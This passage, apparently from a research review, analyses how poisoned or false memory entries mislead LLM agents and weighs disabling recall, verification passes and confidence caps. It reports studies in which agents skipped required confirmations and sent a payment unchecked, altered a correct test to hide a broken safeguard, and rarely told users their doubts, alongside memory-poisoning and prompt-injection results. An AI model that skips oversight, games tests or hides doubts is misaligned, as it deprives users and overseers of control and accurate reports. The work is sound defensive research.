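Wang, Panaganti and Zhou found links between older and newer rules that are consistent with such a cycle but don't prove it. They also compared agents that kept different kinds of memory. On simulated science tasks, an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 44% of the time when it kept only records of what had happened, 34% when it kept only rules drawn from those records, 36% when it kept both and 27% when it had no memory. With Llama-4-Scout, keeping both was slightly worse than having no memory, at 7% against 9%. But with Gemma-4-31B, keeping both gave the best result on these tasks, so stored rules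 aren't always harmful.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports a similar reversal with tools. Agents that benefit from accurate tool results can do worse with persistently misleading results than with none.

Accurate records can mislead too. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) built memories from genuine successes that all came from one kind of situation. With these memories, DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved correctly 99% of the time in that situation but only 27% of the time outside it. Claude Sonnet 5's rate was 100% in that situation and 52% outside it.

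### Whether better models resist

Better models seem to reject more false findings. Opus 4.6 rejected several of the false claims from Park and colleagues that Opus 4 had adopted. *AgentCanary* (2026) planted harmful content in agents' memories and then gave the agents ordinary tasks. Most agents trusted the memory, but Opus 4.6 was a clear exception.

Park and colleagues expect this progress to reach a limit. A newer model knows more, so it can judge more claims unaided, but it won't have learned about systems missing from its training data. It may have been trained on a lot of text about Redis, for example, but none about S. This limit matters for catalogues because developers build them largely to hold what the model doesn't know, such as how one company's code behaves.

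There is some evidence that more capable models defer more. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave agents a tool that predicted the subject of a research paper and was often wrong. The agents' answers matched the tool's 60% of the time with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 98% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter model. Both are small, old models from the Qwen2.5 family, and the prompt told them to consult the tool. The trend may only mean that models become able to use a tool before they become able to recognize its errors, and it is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

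Pan and colleagues wrote false content directly into the memories of six models released in 2026. They scored only questions that a model answered correctly both with no memory and with an accurate one, so every failure meant that the false memory had overridden an ability the model had. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the false content on 20% of multiple-choice questions and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 91%. When the models had to answer in their own words, the rates were 58% and 96%. Each model had a slightly different set of eligible questions, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the choice of model matters a good deal, and even the most resistant model was often misled.

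Yang and colleagues tested larger models with altered web search results, in which a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one. On a set of 90 questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted the wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time when they saw it. Some of that is reasonable, because people give agents search tools to find things the model doesn't know. It is more worrying that the models switched to the wrong answer on 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching. The samples are small, so the true rate for Sonnet 5 could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 55%.

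Results for a single model can also vary by subject. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 outdated documents on subjects where it answered at least 92% of questions correctly unaided. The documents misled it on 74 of 83 medical questions, but on only 12 of 46 about law, 2 of 18 about code and 2 of 15 about policy. The low rate for code is encouraging for catalogues of software findings, though 18 questions are too few for a firm conclusion. None of these studies tested the strongest models now available, so current rates may be lower.

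A model that notices a problem may not act on it. Yang and colleagues also gave 14 mostly smaller models arithmetic problems and a code-running tool that returned wrong results. The models adopted about a third of the wrong answers, even on problems they had solved correctly without the tool. For two Qwen models, the researchers could read the full reasoning in the cases where the model adopted the error. The larger model had remarked that something was wrong in 96% of its cases and had written down the correct value in 64%.

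This is hard to reconcile with the Verification Boundary, which predicts that an agent will reject a claim it has the means to refute. These models could refute the claims and sometimes had the right answer available. Being able to check reduced adoption, which was 13% for addition and 57% for logarithms, but did not prevent it.

The models also rarely included their doubts in their final answers. Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4% of the answers that adopted an error warned the user about it, and most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer. Without that model, the figure was 1.5%.

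## Switching recall off in autonomous modes

Agents rarely pass on their doubts about a recalled finding, so a person who watches the agent work may be the last one able to stop a false entry from doing damage. In autonomous mode there is no such person. This suggests a simple argument for switching recall off there:

1. Some recalled entries are false.
2. Agents often can't tell which ones.
3. A person who supervises an agent catches some of the errors that follow.
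4. In autonomous mode, nobody catches them.
5. So agents in autonomous mode should work without recall.

It is hard to dispute that some entries are false, even in catalogues that nobody has attacked. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out simulated customer-service tasks and store lessons from them. Annotators compared lessons from the retail tasks with the evidence behind them. When an agent wrote up its own work, 22% of the lessons recommended or justified a mistake it had made. With the most careful method, the figure was 5%. All these tasks had at least one failed run, so the share across a whole store is probably lower.

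That agents can't tell is true mainly of claims they have no means of checking. The claims about supervision need a closer look.

### What a supervisor catches

A person can catch an error only if the agent stops at the right moment and the person has some reason to object. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, and almost always before critical actions such as payments. But someone asked to approve "this change is safe" may not see the entry about S or any sign that the agent relied on it.

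A person can also be present without supervising. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of PentestGPT, a system that tries to break into practice machines. In the older version, a person ran every command the model proposed and returned the output, but by design never corrected the plan, and so would not have caught a false finding.

Recalled notes can stop an agent from asking for confirmation. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell agents to stop requesting confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. Each agent wrote itself a note, which the researchers loaded into a new session with a high-stakes task. In one case, the agent recorded "go ahead, no need to check with me" as "do not ask for confirmation" and later sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.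 Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet skipped it 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke this failure and loaded a note every time, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. But nobody had planted anything, and the agents also skipped safety checks they could have run without a person. If recall weakens supervision in this way, a mode may appear to be supervised when it isn't.

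People sometimes check an agent's work even in autonomous mode. Nobody approves the steps, but someone may review the result, as developers did when they accepted or rejected the changes proposed by GitHub's agent. This works for a code change, which can wait for review, but doesn't help once a payment has gone out.

### The trade-off

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because recall also does good. Let w be the share of entries that are wrong, g the gain from a right one, a the rate at which the agent adopts wrong ones, h the share of the resulting errors that a person catches, and L the loss from an error that gets through. Recall then pays, on average, if

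(1 − w)g > w · a · (1 − h) · L

The left side is the chance that an entry is correct times the value of a correct entry. The right side is smaller than it might seem, because a loss occurs only if the entry is false, the agent adopts it and nobody notices.

In the illustrative numbers below, one entry in fifty is wrong (w = 0.02), and an uncaught error does 100 times as much harm as a correct entry does good (g = 1, L = 100).

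| Situation | a | h | Expected gain | Expected harm | Recall pays if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person supervises | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 5.3% |
| Nobody supervises | 0.9 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.8 | 1.1% |
| Nobody supervises, but the agent checks entries | 0.2 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.4 | 4.8% |

With these numbers, recall is worth using under supervision. Without supervision, it does more harm than good unless checking lowers adoption far enough. A supervisor would have to catch about 46% of the errors for recall to break even. But if the loss were 50 instead of 100, unsupervised recall would be worth using even without checking. It would be odd to give the same rule to an agent that tidies documentation and one that moves money, though both may run in autonomous mode.

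In one respect, the formula makes recall look better than it is. It multiplies averages, but w and L tend to be high together, because an attacker who poisons a catalogue will pick a subject where an error does a lot of damage.

It is too harsh in another, since it assumes that an agent without the false entry would have got things right. Zhu and colleagues took retail tasks where the search returned a lesson known to be wrong, and ran them 60 times with the lesson left in, 60 times with it removed and 60 times with it corrected. The agent made the mistake in 50% of runs with the lesson left in, 30% with it removed and 20% with it corrected. It completed the task in 40%, 55% and 65% of runs, respectively. So the agent often made the same mistake without the lesson. Correcting the lesson also worked better than removing it, but switching recall off can only remove it.

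### What recall is worth

Measured gains from memory vary widely. On customer-service tasks not used to build the store, Zhu and colleagues' agent succeeded 76.4% of the time without memory, 76.5% with lessons that an agent had written up from its own work, and 85.1% with lessons that several models had drafted and reviewed.

The retail results allow a rough estimate of when recall stops helping. The reviewed lessons raised the success rate by about 5 percentage points, and a wrong lesson lowered it by about 15 in the cases the researchers examined. If a right lesson adds 5 points, recall helps on average until about a quarter of the retrieved lessons are wrong. This estimate is weak because the researchers selected the cases with wrong lessons, and the 5 points are an average over good and bad retrievals. The bigger problem is that a benchmark treats a failed task as exactly as bad as a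 successful one is good. The argument for switching recall off depends on failures being far worse than that, which success rates don't measure.

Recall also helped on average in the experiments of Wang, Panaganti and Zhou. Across nine combinations of model and task, agents succeeded about 41% of the time with no memory, 49% when they recalled stored conclusions and 54% when they recalled records of past tasks. But recall lowered success in some cases. For example, ExpeL, a system that stores general rules, cut Llama-4-Scout's success on simulated household tasks from 29% to 7%.

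Recall is easiest to justify for facts that exist nowhere else. *Magnolia* (2026) describes a chemistry agent that had to reproduce the settings a project had used in earlier simulations. It passed all 10 checks with its memory on, and between 1 and 4 with it off. When the researchers pasted the relevant facts into the prompt, the agent passed without its memory, so its earlier failures came from missing facts rather than a lack of ability. The test covered only four tasks and a handful of runs, but the result is easy to believe, since the agent could not have worked out a team's chosen conventions from chemistry alone.

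A catalogue is most useful for facts that the agent can't work out or look up, but agents almost always adopt false claims of that kind. The entries with the highest g therefore also have the highest a, which is a problem for both sides of the argument.

Recall may be worth little where the agent can check the source directly. Hjarni's *What Should Your AI Actually Remember?* recounts a post on the blog 12 Grams of Carbon, whose author tried letting agents search old session transcripts from a large codebase and dropped the idea. Hjarni argues that by the end of a good session, anything valuable is already in the code or its documentation. The account is second-hand, gives no figures and comes from a company that sells a rival way of storing notes, but the explanation is sensible.

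Lovelace and colleagues found no benefit either. They gave both versions of PentestGPT a store of notes on what the agent had already examined. The newer version, running on Claude Opus 4.8, broke into all three practice machines with and without the notes. On one machine the notes seemed to cut planning decisions from 9.0 to 6.3, but with only three runs in each condition, they attributed the difference to chance. The older version, tested on one machine, took 2.9 times as long to reason in each cycle with the notes, because updating them required an extra call to the model.

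These results are weaker evidence about shared catalogues than they seem, because the notes started empty in every run and nothing carried over from earlier tasks. The notes were meant to stop the agent from repeating work it had forgotten, but in the newer version it never forgot any. A designer who adds recall by default would still take on the drawbacks seen in these runs, whether or not recall helped.

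### Partial forms of recall

A designer can also let autonomous agents read the catalogue but not write to it. Zhu and colleagues' agents read from a store that the researchers froze before testing, and still gained about 9 points. Cloudflare's *Conversation state and memory* documents memory blocks that an agent can read but not change. Read-only access stops an unsupervised agent from adding its own mistakes, so w doesn't grow, but the agent can still adopt whatever is already there. Turning recall off while still allowing writes has a less obvious flaw, because the agent will store what it picks up and supervised agents will recall it later.

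Another option is to recall only reviewed entries. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, an agent with no lessons succeeded 78.1% of the time. With one, two and three lessons from a reviewed store, it succeeded 86.0%, 87.5% and 88.6% of the time. With an unreviewed store, its success rate was 82.5% with one lesson but fell to 81.0% with two and 79.3% with three. The models also drafted the lessons differently for the two stores, so the gap can't be attributed to review alone.

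In a sample of proposed lessons, review by language models cut the share that were wrong from 20% to about 3.5%, but it also removed 18% of the correct ones. The remaining share of wrong lessons is still too high for the unsupervised agent in the illustrative example, which needed a share below 1.1%. Human reviewers may do better or worse than the language models did.

A designer could also remove the conclusion from an entry, so that the agent recalls only a lead. "Function S cleans this input" would become "an earlier agent looked into how this input is cleaned, starting with S". The agent then knows where to look but has no conclusion to adopt. It has to repeat some of the work, and a lead is useless for entries like the chemistry project's conventions, where the entry is the only evidence.

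No study seems to have directly tested switching recall off in autonomous modes. The nearest evidence comes from agents that recall records of what happened but not the lessons drawn from them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou built a system that stores only records, draws fresh guidance from them when a task needs it, then discards that guidance. It averaged 59.9%, better than any of the stores that kept their conclusions. Discarding the guidance beat storing it in all four direct comparisons, by 3 to 28 points.

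Liang and colleagues found something similar with agents that had repaired outdated software tests. The agents then faced a correct test that had exposed a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that let anyone delete data. When Claude Sonnet 5 had its own notes from the earlier repairs, it altered the test in 82% of runs so that the fault went undetected. It did so in 1% of runs when it had the raw transcripts of the same repairs, and in 3% when it had no memory.

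However, records aren't safe in general. Sonnet 4.6 hid the fault in 45% of runs with transcripts and in 11% without memory. In the experiments on skipped confirmations, transcripts did about as much harm as notes when the agent was working through a batch of decisions. A record can also contain the original mistake or an attacker's text.

Other partial measures restrict which models can recall notes, or when. In the newer version of PentestGPT, one model plans and another carries out each task, and Lovelace and colleagues let only the planning model, called the Supervisor, read the notes. They had first given both models access, but the model carrying out the tasks used so many turns on lookups that it once ran out of turns one step before gaining full control of the machine. Restricting access saves turns, but a false entry that reaches the planner can still misdirect the whole run.

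Letting the agent decide when to use recall is unreliable. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, agents given that choice searched their memory in only 57.3% of sessions on average, and most of the memory systems tested did worse than when searches happened at fixed points. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) proposes a rule based on the type of task, under which memory may affect how an agent presents a factual answer but not the answer itself. That is reasonable for a user's preferences, but it would amount to switching recall off for a catalogue of findings, which is meant to change factual answers.

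### Web pages, and products with a switch

An agent without recall still reads web pages, emails and files, any of which may be poisoned. OpenAI tested how well ChatGPT agent resisted planted instructions it encountered in its visual browser. The model ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of cases, but resisted attempts to make it fetch and leak private data in only 67%. These figures are from 2025 and don't reflect the product's other protections. OpenAI separately describes a 2025 email attack that worked half the time in testing.

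The objection is correct, but it only shows that switching recall off is not enough by itself. Switching recall off keeps a poisoned page from misleading later agents through the catalogue, but it doesn't protect an agent that reads the page directly.

No product seems to document a switch that turns recall off because nobody is supervising the agent. Subscribers can turn off GitHub's Copilot Memory, but that is a general preference. The closest case is ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025 with memory disabled, saying it might revisit the decision. Its stated reason was that attackers might use planted instructions to steal private data from the memory, not that the memory might contain false entries. The agent also had some supervision, since it asked for confirmation before certain actions and paused on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, if the user stopped watching.

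## Checking a recalled finding again

Disabling an agent's recall prevents it from using true findings as well as false ones. The agent could instead test each recalled finding before relying on it. How well this works depends on how many false findings the test catches and how many true ones it rejects.

A verification pass relies on evidence that would be the same if nobody had written the entry. To check the claim "function S cleans this input", the pass can use the current source code, but not a project summary that another agent wrote from the catalogue, because that summary would repeat the claim whether or not S existed.

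Asking the model whether it is sure does not count as a verification pass, because the model only reads the same entry again, often next to its own argument for relying on it, and gets no new evidence about S. *MemGuard* (2026), a system for managing agents' memories, similarly requires its verifier to judge a past task from the logged evidence and does not let it treat the model's confidence as a sign of success.

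### Five steps

A full pass would go as follows:

1. Extract the claim from the entry.
2. List what would refute it.
3. Gather evidence that doesn't derive from the entry.
4. Try to refute the claim in a fresh context.
5. Record the finding as confirmed, refuted or undecided, along with the evidence.

No study seems to have tested this exact sequence, though several have tested parts of it.

The entry about S contains at least three claims: that S exists, that the input passes through S before it reaches the database query, and that S removes anything that could change the query. The flaw is harmless only if all three are true. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, point out that well-supported facts can be combined into a statement that the evidence doesn't establish. For example, S might exist and work properly, and the page might call it, but only after the query has run. A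 verifier that checked each part separately could miss this. In Liu and Zhao's tests, the models that decided which memories to store let through 59% to 89% of the unsupported ones.

Listing the refuting evidence in advance makes it harder to explain away later. Any of three results would count against the entry about S: S does not exist in the code or its libraries, the input can reach the query without passing through S, or a harmless test input passes through S and still changes the query.

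The verifier then searches the branch under review, follows the input to the query and runs the test. The comment in which a programmer planned to write S should not count as evidence. It is older than the entry, so it wasn't derived from the entry, but it misled the earlier agent and could mislead the next one in the same way. Good evidence therefore shouldn't derive from the entry or share its origin.

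A verifier with a fresh context receives the claim and access to the code, but not the first agent's reasoning. *QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes mathematical proofs, reports that a model checking a proof in the session where it wrote it tended to accept its own flawed arguments. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested the idea more carefully and found that a second review caught more errors in a new session than in the old one. That experiment used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and errors that the researcher planted in artificial documents.

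If the search covers everywhere S could be and finds nothing, the verifier records the claim as refuted. Refuting the claim doesn't prove the flaw is exploitable, since something else may clean the input, so the agent still has to finish its review. If S exists and passes the tests, the claim is confirmed for that version of the code. If S belongs to a private library that the agent can't open, the claim stays undecided.

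Inconclusive results may be common. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that debugs teams of agents by testing guesses about what went wrong. A model picks a step as the likely cause of a failure and changes the instruction there, and the system reruns the task from that point three times. The guess counts as validated if at least two reruns succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the change at least twice and still make little progress. Depending on the dataset, between 29% and 67% of the trials were inconclusive.

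Many of those trials failed because an agent couldn't carry out the new instruction. When Ma and colleagues added a tool for scrolling to the bottom of a page and improved PDF handling, the system solved three cases that had been inconclusive. So an inconclusive verdict is more useful if it records what the verifier lacked.

### Instructions, second opinions and second sources

GitHub's coding agents do a simple version of this pass when they check the lines of code that an entry cites. To test this, GitHub planted false entries that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents noticed the contradictions in every test case and stored corrected entries. GitHub doesn't say how many cases it tried, and the cases were easy because the agent could always read the code that proved the entry wrong. Letting agents store corrections is also risky, because a mistaken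 refutation could replace a true entry with a false one.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues compared several kinds of check on the invented input-cleaning function in their software database. They first gave the agent stricter standing instructions to verify all tool results independently and to treat outside data as possibly compromised. These had no measurable effect. The models acknowledged the instructions in their reasoning but still accepted the false data.

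Another check was a "devil's advocate", a follow-up message that challenged the agent's first answer. The blind version asked in general terms whether any of the evidence might be unreliable. The named version named the function and asked whether an attacker could have inserted it. In a separate test, the agent could search the source code as well as the database.

| Check | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
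|---|---|---|---|
| Blind challenge: objected to false data | 100% | 96.7% | 73.3% |
| Blind challenge: objected to genuine data | 100% | 96.7% | 73.3% |
| Named challenge: objected to false data | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Code search: no longer simply trusted the false data | 10 of 10 | 6 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The first row alone would make the blind challenge look excellent. But the models objected to genuine data exactly as often, so their objections carried no information. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

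odds that the entry is false after an objection = odds before × (rate of objecting to false entries ÷ rate of objecting to true ones)

For the blind challenge the ratio is 1, so an objection doesn't change the odds that an entry is false. When false entries are rare, even a fairly good verifier can be wrong most of the times it objects. Suppose one entry in fifty is false, and a verifier objects to 90% of false entries and 10% of true ones. Its objection raises the chance that an entry is false from 2% to only about 16%. An agent should therefore reject an entry because of what the verifier found, such as a missing function, and not merely because the verifier objected.

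The named challenge looks much better, but its reported results cover only false data. A model that abandons a fake function when someone suggests sabotage might abandon a real one too. The person writing the challenge also had to know which item to suspect, and identifying that item is most of the problem. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues add that their test tool returned the same data whatever the agent asked, which may have distorted the results by making the models suspicious once they were prompted to reconsider.

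Code search differs because it adds evidence about whether the function exists. Sonnet and Gemini mostly pointed out the contradiction and recommended further investigation, a sensible response when two sources disagree. The samples were small, and the search always returned a clear "not found", whereas a search of a real codebase might return dozens of partial matches.

A second source helps only if a false claim would make it look different. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues' agent had earlier kept its conclusion when the team's work records didn't mention the function. That omission was weak evidence that the function didn't exist, because teams write many functions without recording each one. Finding no match in a complete code search is much stronger evidence.

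Park and colleagues got good results from an instruction alone. They prompted the agent to separate what it could verify from what it couldn't, and adoption of false claims about outside software, such as the Chrome browser, fell from 100% to zero in four challenges and to about zero in a fifth.

The agent marked these claims as unverified, without having disproved them, and returned to a strategy based on the challenge's own source code. Having that code to rely on probably explains why an instruction worked here but not in the other study, where the agents seem to have had only the corrupted database. Park and colleagues likewise note that their method can't create evidence that doesn't exist. They don't report how the prompt affects true claims about outside software, but an agent following it would presumably set many of those aside too.

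The checks that worked gave the agent something to reason from other than the false finding, while the ones that failed mostly asked it to think harder about the same data. More evidence doesn't always help, though. When Liu and Zhao gave their verifiers a longer history to check memories against, two of the models accepted even more unsupported ones. Several plausible facts on the same subject can make a false combination of them look well founded.

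### When the evidence is false too

An attacker may control the evidence as well as the entry. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied penetration-testing agents, which look for security flaws in a system with its owner's permission. The agents tested Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice website. In half the runs, software between the agent and the site altered certain replies after the site had processed the request. The flaws were still there, but the agent saw false evidence about them.

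The 450 runs, in 225 matched pairs, used five models from different companies, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A run counted as a success only if the agent obtained direct evidence of the flaw and reported it, and the record of its work supported the report.

| Evidence that the altered replies hid | How often | Success with honest replies | Success with altered replies |
|---|---|---|---|
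| A successful attack through the database query | Every time | 44.0% | 0% |
| Access to another customer's basket | The first two times | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| A password hash inside a login token | Once | 84.0% | 58.7% |

When the deception stopped after one or two replies, many agents recovered by trying again. Of the 45 runs that found the password hash despite the altered reply, 44 ended with a supported report, so the agents could use unaltered evidence once they had it.

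The database attack was harder because the false replies never stopped. The agents took a median of 14 extra actions, nine of them repeats. In 19 of the 75 runs they tried a different kind of attack, a different page or an independent cross-check, but none of these produced proof. Another form of the request would have revealed the flaw, but no agent found it. Giving agents twice as much time in a further 18 pairs didn't help either.

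All of these agents had instructions to keep a "belief ledger", a running list of what they believed about the site. Each belief came with its source, a confidence level of low, medium or high, and a status of unverified, verified, contradicted or rejected. The site's replies counted as observations, not facts. An agent could mark a finding as verified only after concrete behaviour proved it, and had to downgrade a verified belief if new evidence contradicted it.

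The ledger is a sensible way to record the results of a verification pass, and a catalogue could store the same fields. But every agent had it in every run, so the experiment can't show whether it helped, and the database runs went badly even with it. Careful records keep an agent from confusing a claim with a fact, but the agent still has to get the missing evidence elsewhere.

The agents in *ATOBench* had no catalogue, but a verifier checking the entry about S could be misled in the same way. If every attack on the live website appears to fail, it might record that S works when something is hiding the successful attacks. A failed attempt to refute a claim is good evidence for the claim only if the attempt would have succeeded had the claim been false. The verifier could test this by first attacking a page known to have the flaw, although a selective deception might not hide successful attacks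 on that page. Reading the source code as well would be safer, because whoever controls the site's replies may not control the code.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues note that an attacker who adds a fake function to the database might also add a matching file to the code. That's harder, because changes to source code usually go through human review and automated tests, but the researchers didn't try it. Comparing several documents has a similar weakness. Park and colleagues found that it substantially reduced adoption when a correct document was available but failed when none was. They suggest that an attacker could publish several false write-ups that agree, so a verifier that counts sources would need to check whether those sources are independent.

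Outdated evidence can mislead a verifier even without an attacker. *Route to Remember* (2026) describes a verifier that compares a model's answer with a store of memories and labels it supported, conflicting or unsupported. When the store contained superseded facts, a third of the verdicts were "conflicting". After the researchers merged or replaced those facts, the share fell to about 1%. A verifier for a catalogue might likewise reject a true entry because an old one contradicts it.

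Some claims can't be settled with the evidence an agent has. Park and colleagues' Verification Boundary predicts that agents will adopt such claims almost every time. Checking such a claim again can't confirm or refute it, but it can stop the agent from treating it as confirmed. Sometimes the agent could get more evidence, for instance by checking which version of a program is running. For a team's undocumented conventions, the only source may be the people who chose them.

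### Verifiers that make the same mistakes

A verifier keeps its model's reasoning tendencies even in a fresh context. *QED* reports that after verification was moved into a separate call to the same model, it still missed subtle flaws in that model's proofs. The verification stage was later made more independent. The paper draws on experience with research-level mathematics and gives no error rates.

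Checking a finding again with a different model may not catch an error, because different models can share a weakness. A vote among Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues' nine models, which came from three companies, would have made the invented function look extremely reliable. All nine shared the corrupted database, and adding more models would not have changed that.

Reviewers also raise false alarms, especially if their job is to find fault. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models checked AI-generated work for errors. Reviewers using the same model that had produced the work reported 374 real problems and 1,106 false ones, so about three in four complaints were wrong. The false problems were more often rated minor (70%, compared with about 46% of the real ones). Reviewers using other models raised nearly 2,000 false alarms.

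A verifier can still be useful when it runs on the same model as the original agent. *VeriHarness* (2026), a system for checking long tasks, lists several reasons. The verifier can concentrate on one claim, while the original agent had to finish a whole task. It can look up a source or repeat a calculation that the first agent skipped, even though both have the same tools. It can also follow a checklist based on past failures. In the code review, the first agent looked for flaws throughout a change, while the verifier only has to check whether S exists.

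The DoVer experiments offer some support for testing over self-criticism. Ma and colleagues tried two methods in which a model criticised a failed result and then revised it or gave the agents another round. Neither method fixed any of 26 failed tasks. DoVer, which changes a suspected step and reruns the task, succeeded in 17.6% of trials. The comparison isn't quite fair, because DoVer could intervene at several points in each task, and one of the self-criticism methods let the agents use their tools again. DoVer's advantage may therefore come partly from intervening earlier and more often.

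### What checking costs

GitHub says that checking an entry by reading its cited lines takes a few operations and adds no noticeable delay. Running the code or searching for counterexamples takes more work. A check can also do harm by wrongly rejecting a true entry.

Take an unsupervised agent. As before, w is the share of entries that are wrong, a the rate at which the agent adopts them, L the loss from each resulting error and g the gain from a right entry. Let d be the share of those errors that the pass prevents, f the share of true entries it rejects, and c its cost per entry. Checking pays, on average, if

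w · a · d · L > (1 − w) · f · g + c

Suppose w is 0.02, a is 0.9, L is 100 and g is 1, and the verifier catches 90% of errors but rejects 10% of true entries. The left side is 1.62 and the loss from rejecting true entries is about 0.1, so the pass is worthwhile if the resources it uses are worth no more than about one and a half times the value of a correct entry. If an error does no more harm than a correct entry does good (L = 1), the left side falls to about 0.02, and the same pass would do net harm even if it used no resources. A verifier that rejects everything has the same effect as switching recall off, but uses more resources.

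Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on costs in *Vestrum*. They had language models search for improvements to the software around an agent, and the search tried many kinds of check. One was an auditor that ran adversarial test cases on finished programming work. On one task it raised the score from at most 11 out of 15 to between 13 and 15. Across six tasks, however, the gain could have been due to chance, and the agent used 3.2 times as many tokens (the units of text for which developers usually pay). Another check, in which a model wrote failing tests for delivered code, improved two tasks but used 18 to 43 times as many tokens.

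Auditors that re-examined every finished answer did worse. On questions about agents' past work, one auditor rewrote 82 of 120 answers, correcting 5 and spoiling 9. On questions about long conversations, another changed 22 answers, improving 2 and making 6 worse. Three of those 6 had been correct until the auditor replaced them with a statement of doubt. The first auditor spoiled more answers than it corrected even though it had independent evidence in the original records. It ran on GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, and was told that the records should override the answer. A more selective version, told to keep an answer unless the records contradicted it, corrected 6 and spoiled 4.

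The search kept checks that ran before the agent committed to a result. One compared each new note with the material it summarised and changed 17 of the 18 notes it examined. That count alone doesn't show that the check works, since a verifier that flags nearly everything may be as uninformative as the blind challenge. There is better evidence from two of the finished systems, where switching the checks off lowered the average score from 70.8 to 64.1 on tasks where agents had to discover hidden rules, and from 75.1% to 73.2% on questions about conversations.

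Entries in a catalogue probably need checking both when agents write them and when agents use them. Checking an entry when it is written can catch a misread comment while the original material is still available, which benefits every later reader. But it can't catch the later deletion of a function that the entry describes. GitHub considered having a separate service clean up its entries and decided against it, partly because agents would still have to compare each entry with the current code when they used it.

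Designers can also save money by deciding which entries to check. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, use information about the entries to look for coordinated poisoning before they ask a language model for its opinion. For each group of retrieved entries, their system calculates three numbers:

- the share of pairs that were written close together in time
- 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries
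- the largest share of entries that carry the same context label, such as a session name

In one example, a search returns four entries. One writer added three of them within four seconds, in the same session, and the fourth is a legitimate definition from another source. Three of the six possible pairs are close in time, which gives a score of 0.5. Having two writers for four entries also gives 0.5, and the shared session gives 0.75. The system combines these into a score of 0.91, above its threshold of 0.78, and flags the group without a model call. If the combined score is below the threshold, a language model judges each entry separately.

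The model alone caught 38% of the poisoned groups on average. Adding the metadata check raised this to 99% and reduced model calls by 67.8%. But the metadata check also reached 99% without the model, so the model added little except some protection against attacks that the test didn't include. The model's low detection rate isn't surprising, since it saw only the entry and a few details about it, with no outside evidence. The models tested were also small or fairly old, and the largest was Llama-3.1-70B.

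The saving may not carry over to a real catalogue. Each test set-up had 60 poisoned groups and 30 clean ones. Under the published algorithm, every group that passes the metadata check goes to the model, so nearly all the saving came from poisoned groups. In a catalogue where almost everything is clean, most groups would still need model calls. The system also wrongly flagged 9.6% of clean groups, slightly more than the 8.2% it was designed to allow. False alarms could be more common where one agent records several findings about the same code in a single session, because this honest work looks much like a coordinated attack.

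Deshmukh and colleagues exclude attacks that use only one poisoned entry, since their method works by comparing entries. MemPoison needs only one planted entry, and the method would also miss a single honest mistake like the one about S. When an attacker disguised all three signals, the detection rate fell to 47%. Metadata can help a designer decide which entries to check first, but an entry with an unremarkable history still needs checking before an agent relies on it for a high-stakes action.

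## Capping confidence in what cannot be confirmed

A verification pass can leave a claim undecided, and agents adopt almost every claim that they can't check. A confidence cap is meant to stop an agent from treating such a claim as settled:

reported confidence = min(the model's confidence, the limit for the finding's check status)

Suppose the confidence cap is 0.81 for unchecked findings and 0.95 for findings that passed a check. A model that is 99% sure of the unchecked entry about S must report 0.81. The cap never raises confidence, so a model that is 60% sure still reports 0.60.

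The cap applies to confidence in the claim, which here is the probability that S cleans the input. Relevance to the query and trust in the source are separate quantities. Aegis, an open-source memory system, assigns trust by channel, ranking a user's messages above web pages and tool results. Karunanidhi (2026), who developed Aegis, points out in *Utility Under Attack* that an untrusted entry may be accurate and a trusted one wrong. If a system averages the three numbers, high relevance can make up for weak evidence.

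### Deriving a limit

A sensible limit matches how often findings with a given status turn out to be true. Let q be the share of retrieved entries on a question that are poisoned, and r the rate at which honest entries are right. If every poisoned entry is false, the chance that an unchecked entry is true is

p = (1 − q)r

With q = 0.1 and r = 0.9, that is 0.81. Now suppose the agent runs a check that passes a share s of true claims and a share u of false ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the claim is true becomes

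after a pass: ps / (ps + (1 − p)u)

after a failure: p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − u))

The table uses a check that passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones.

| Share of retrieved entries poisoned | Unchecked | Passed the check | Failed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.09 |

When half the retrieved entries are poisoned, an entry that passed the check deserves slightly less confidence than an unchecked entry in the cleaner case. A fixed rule such as "checked findings get 0.95" would therefore set confidence far too high during an attack.

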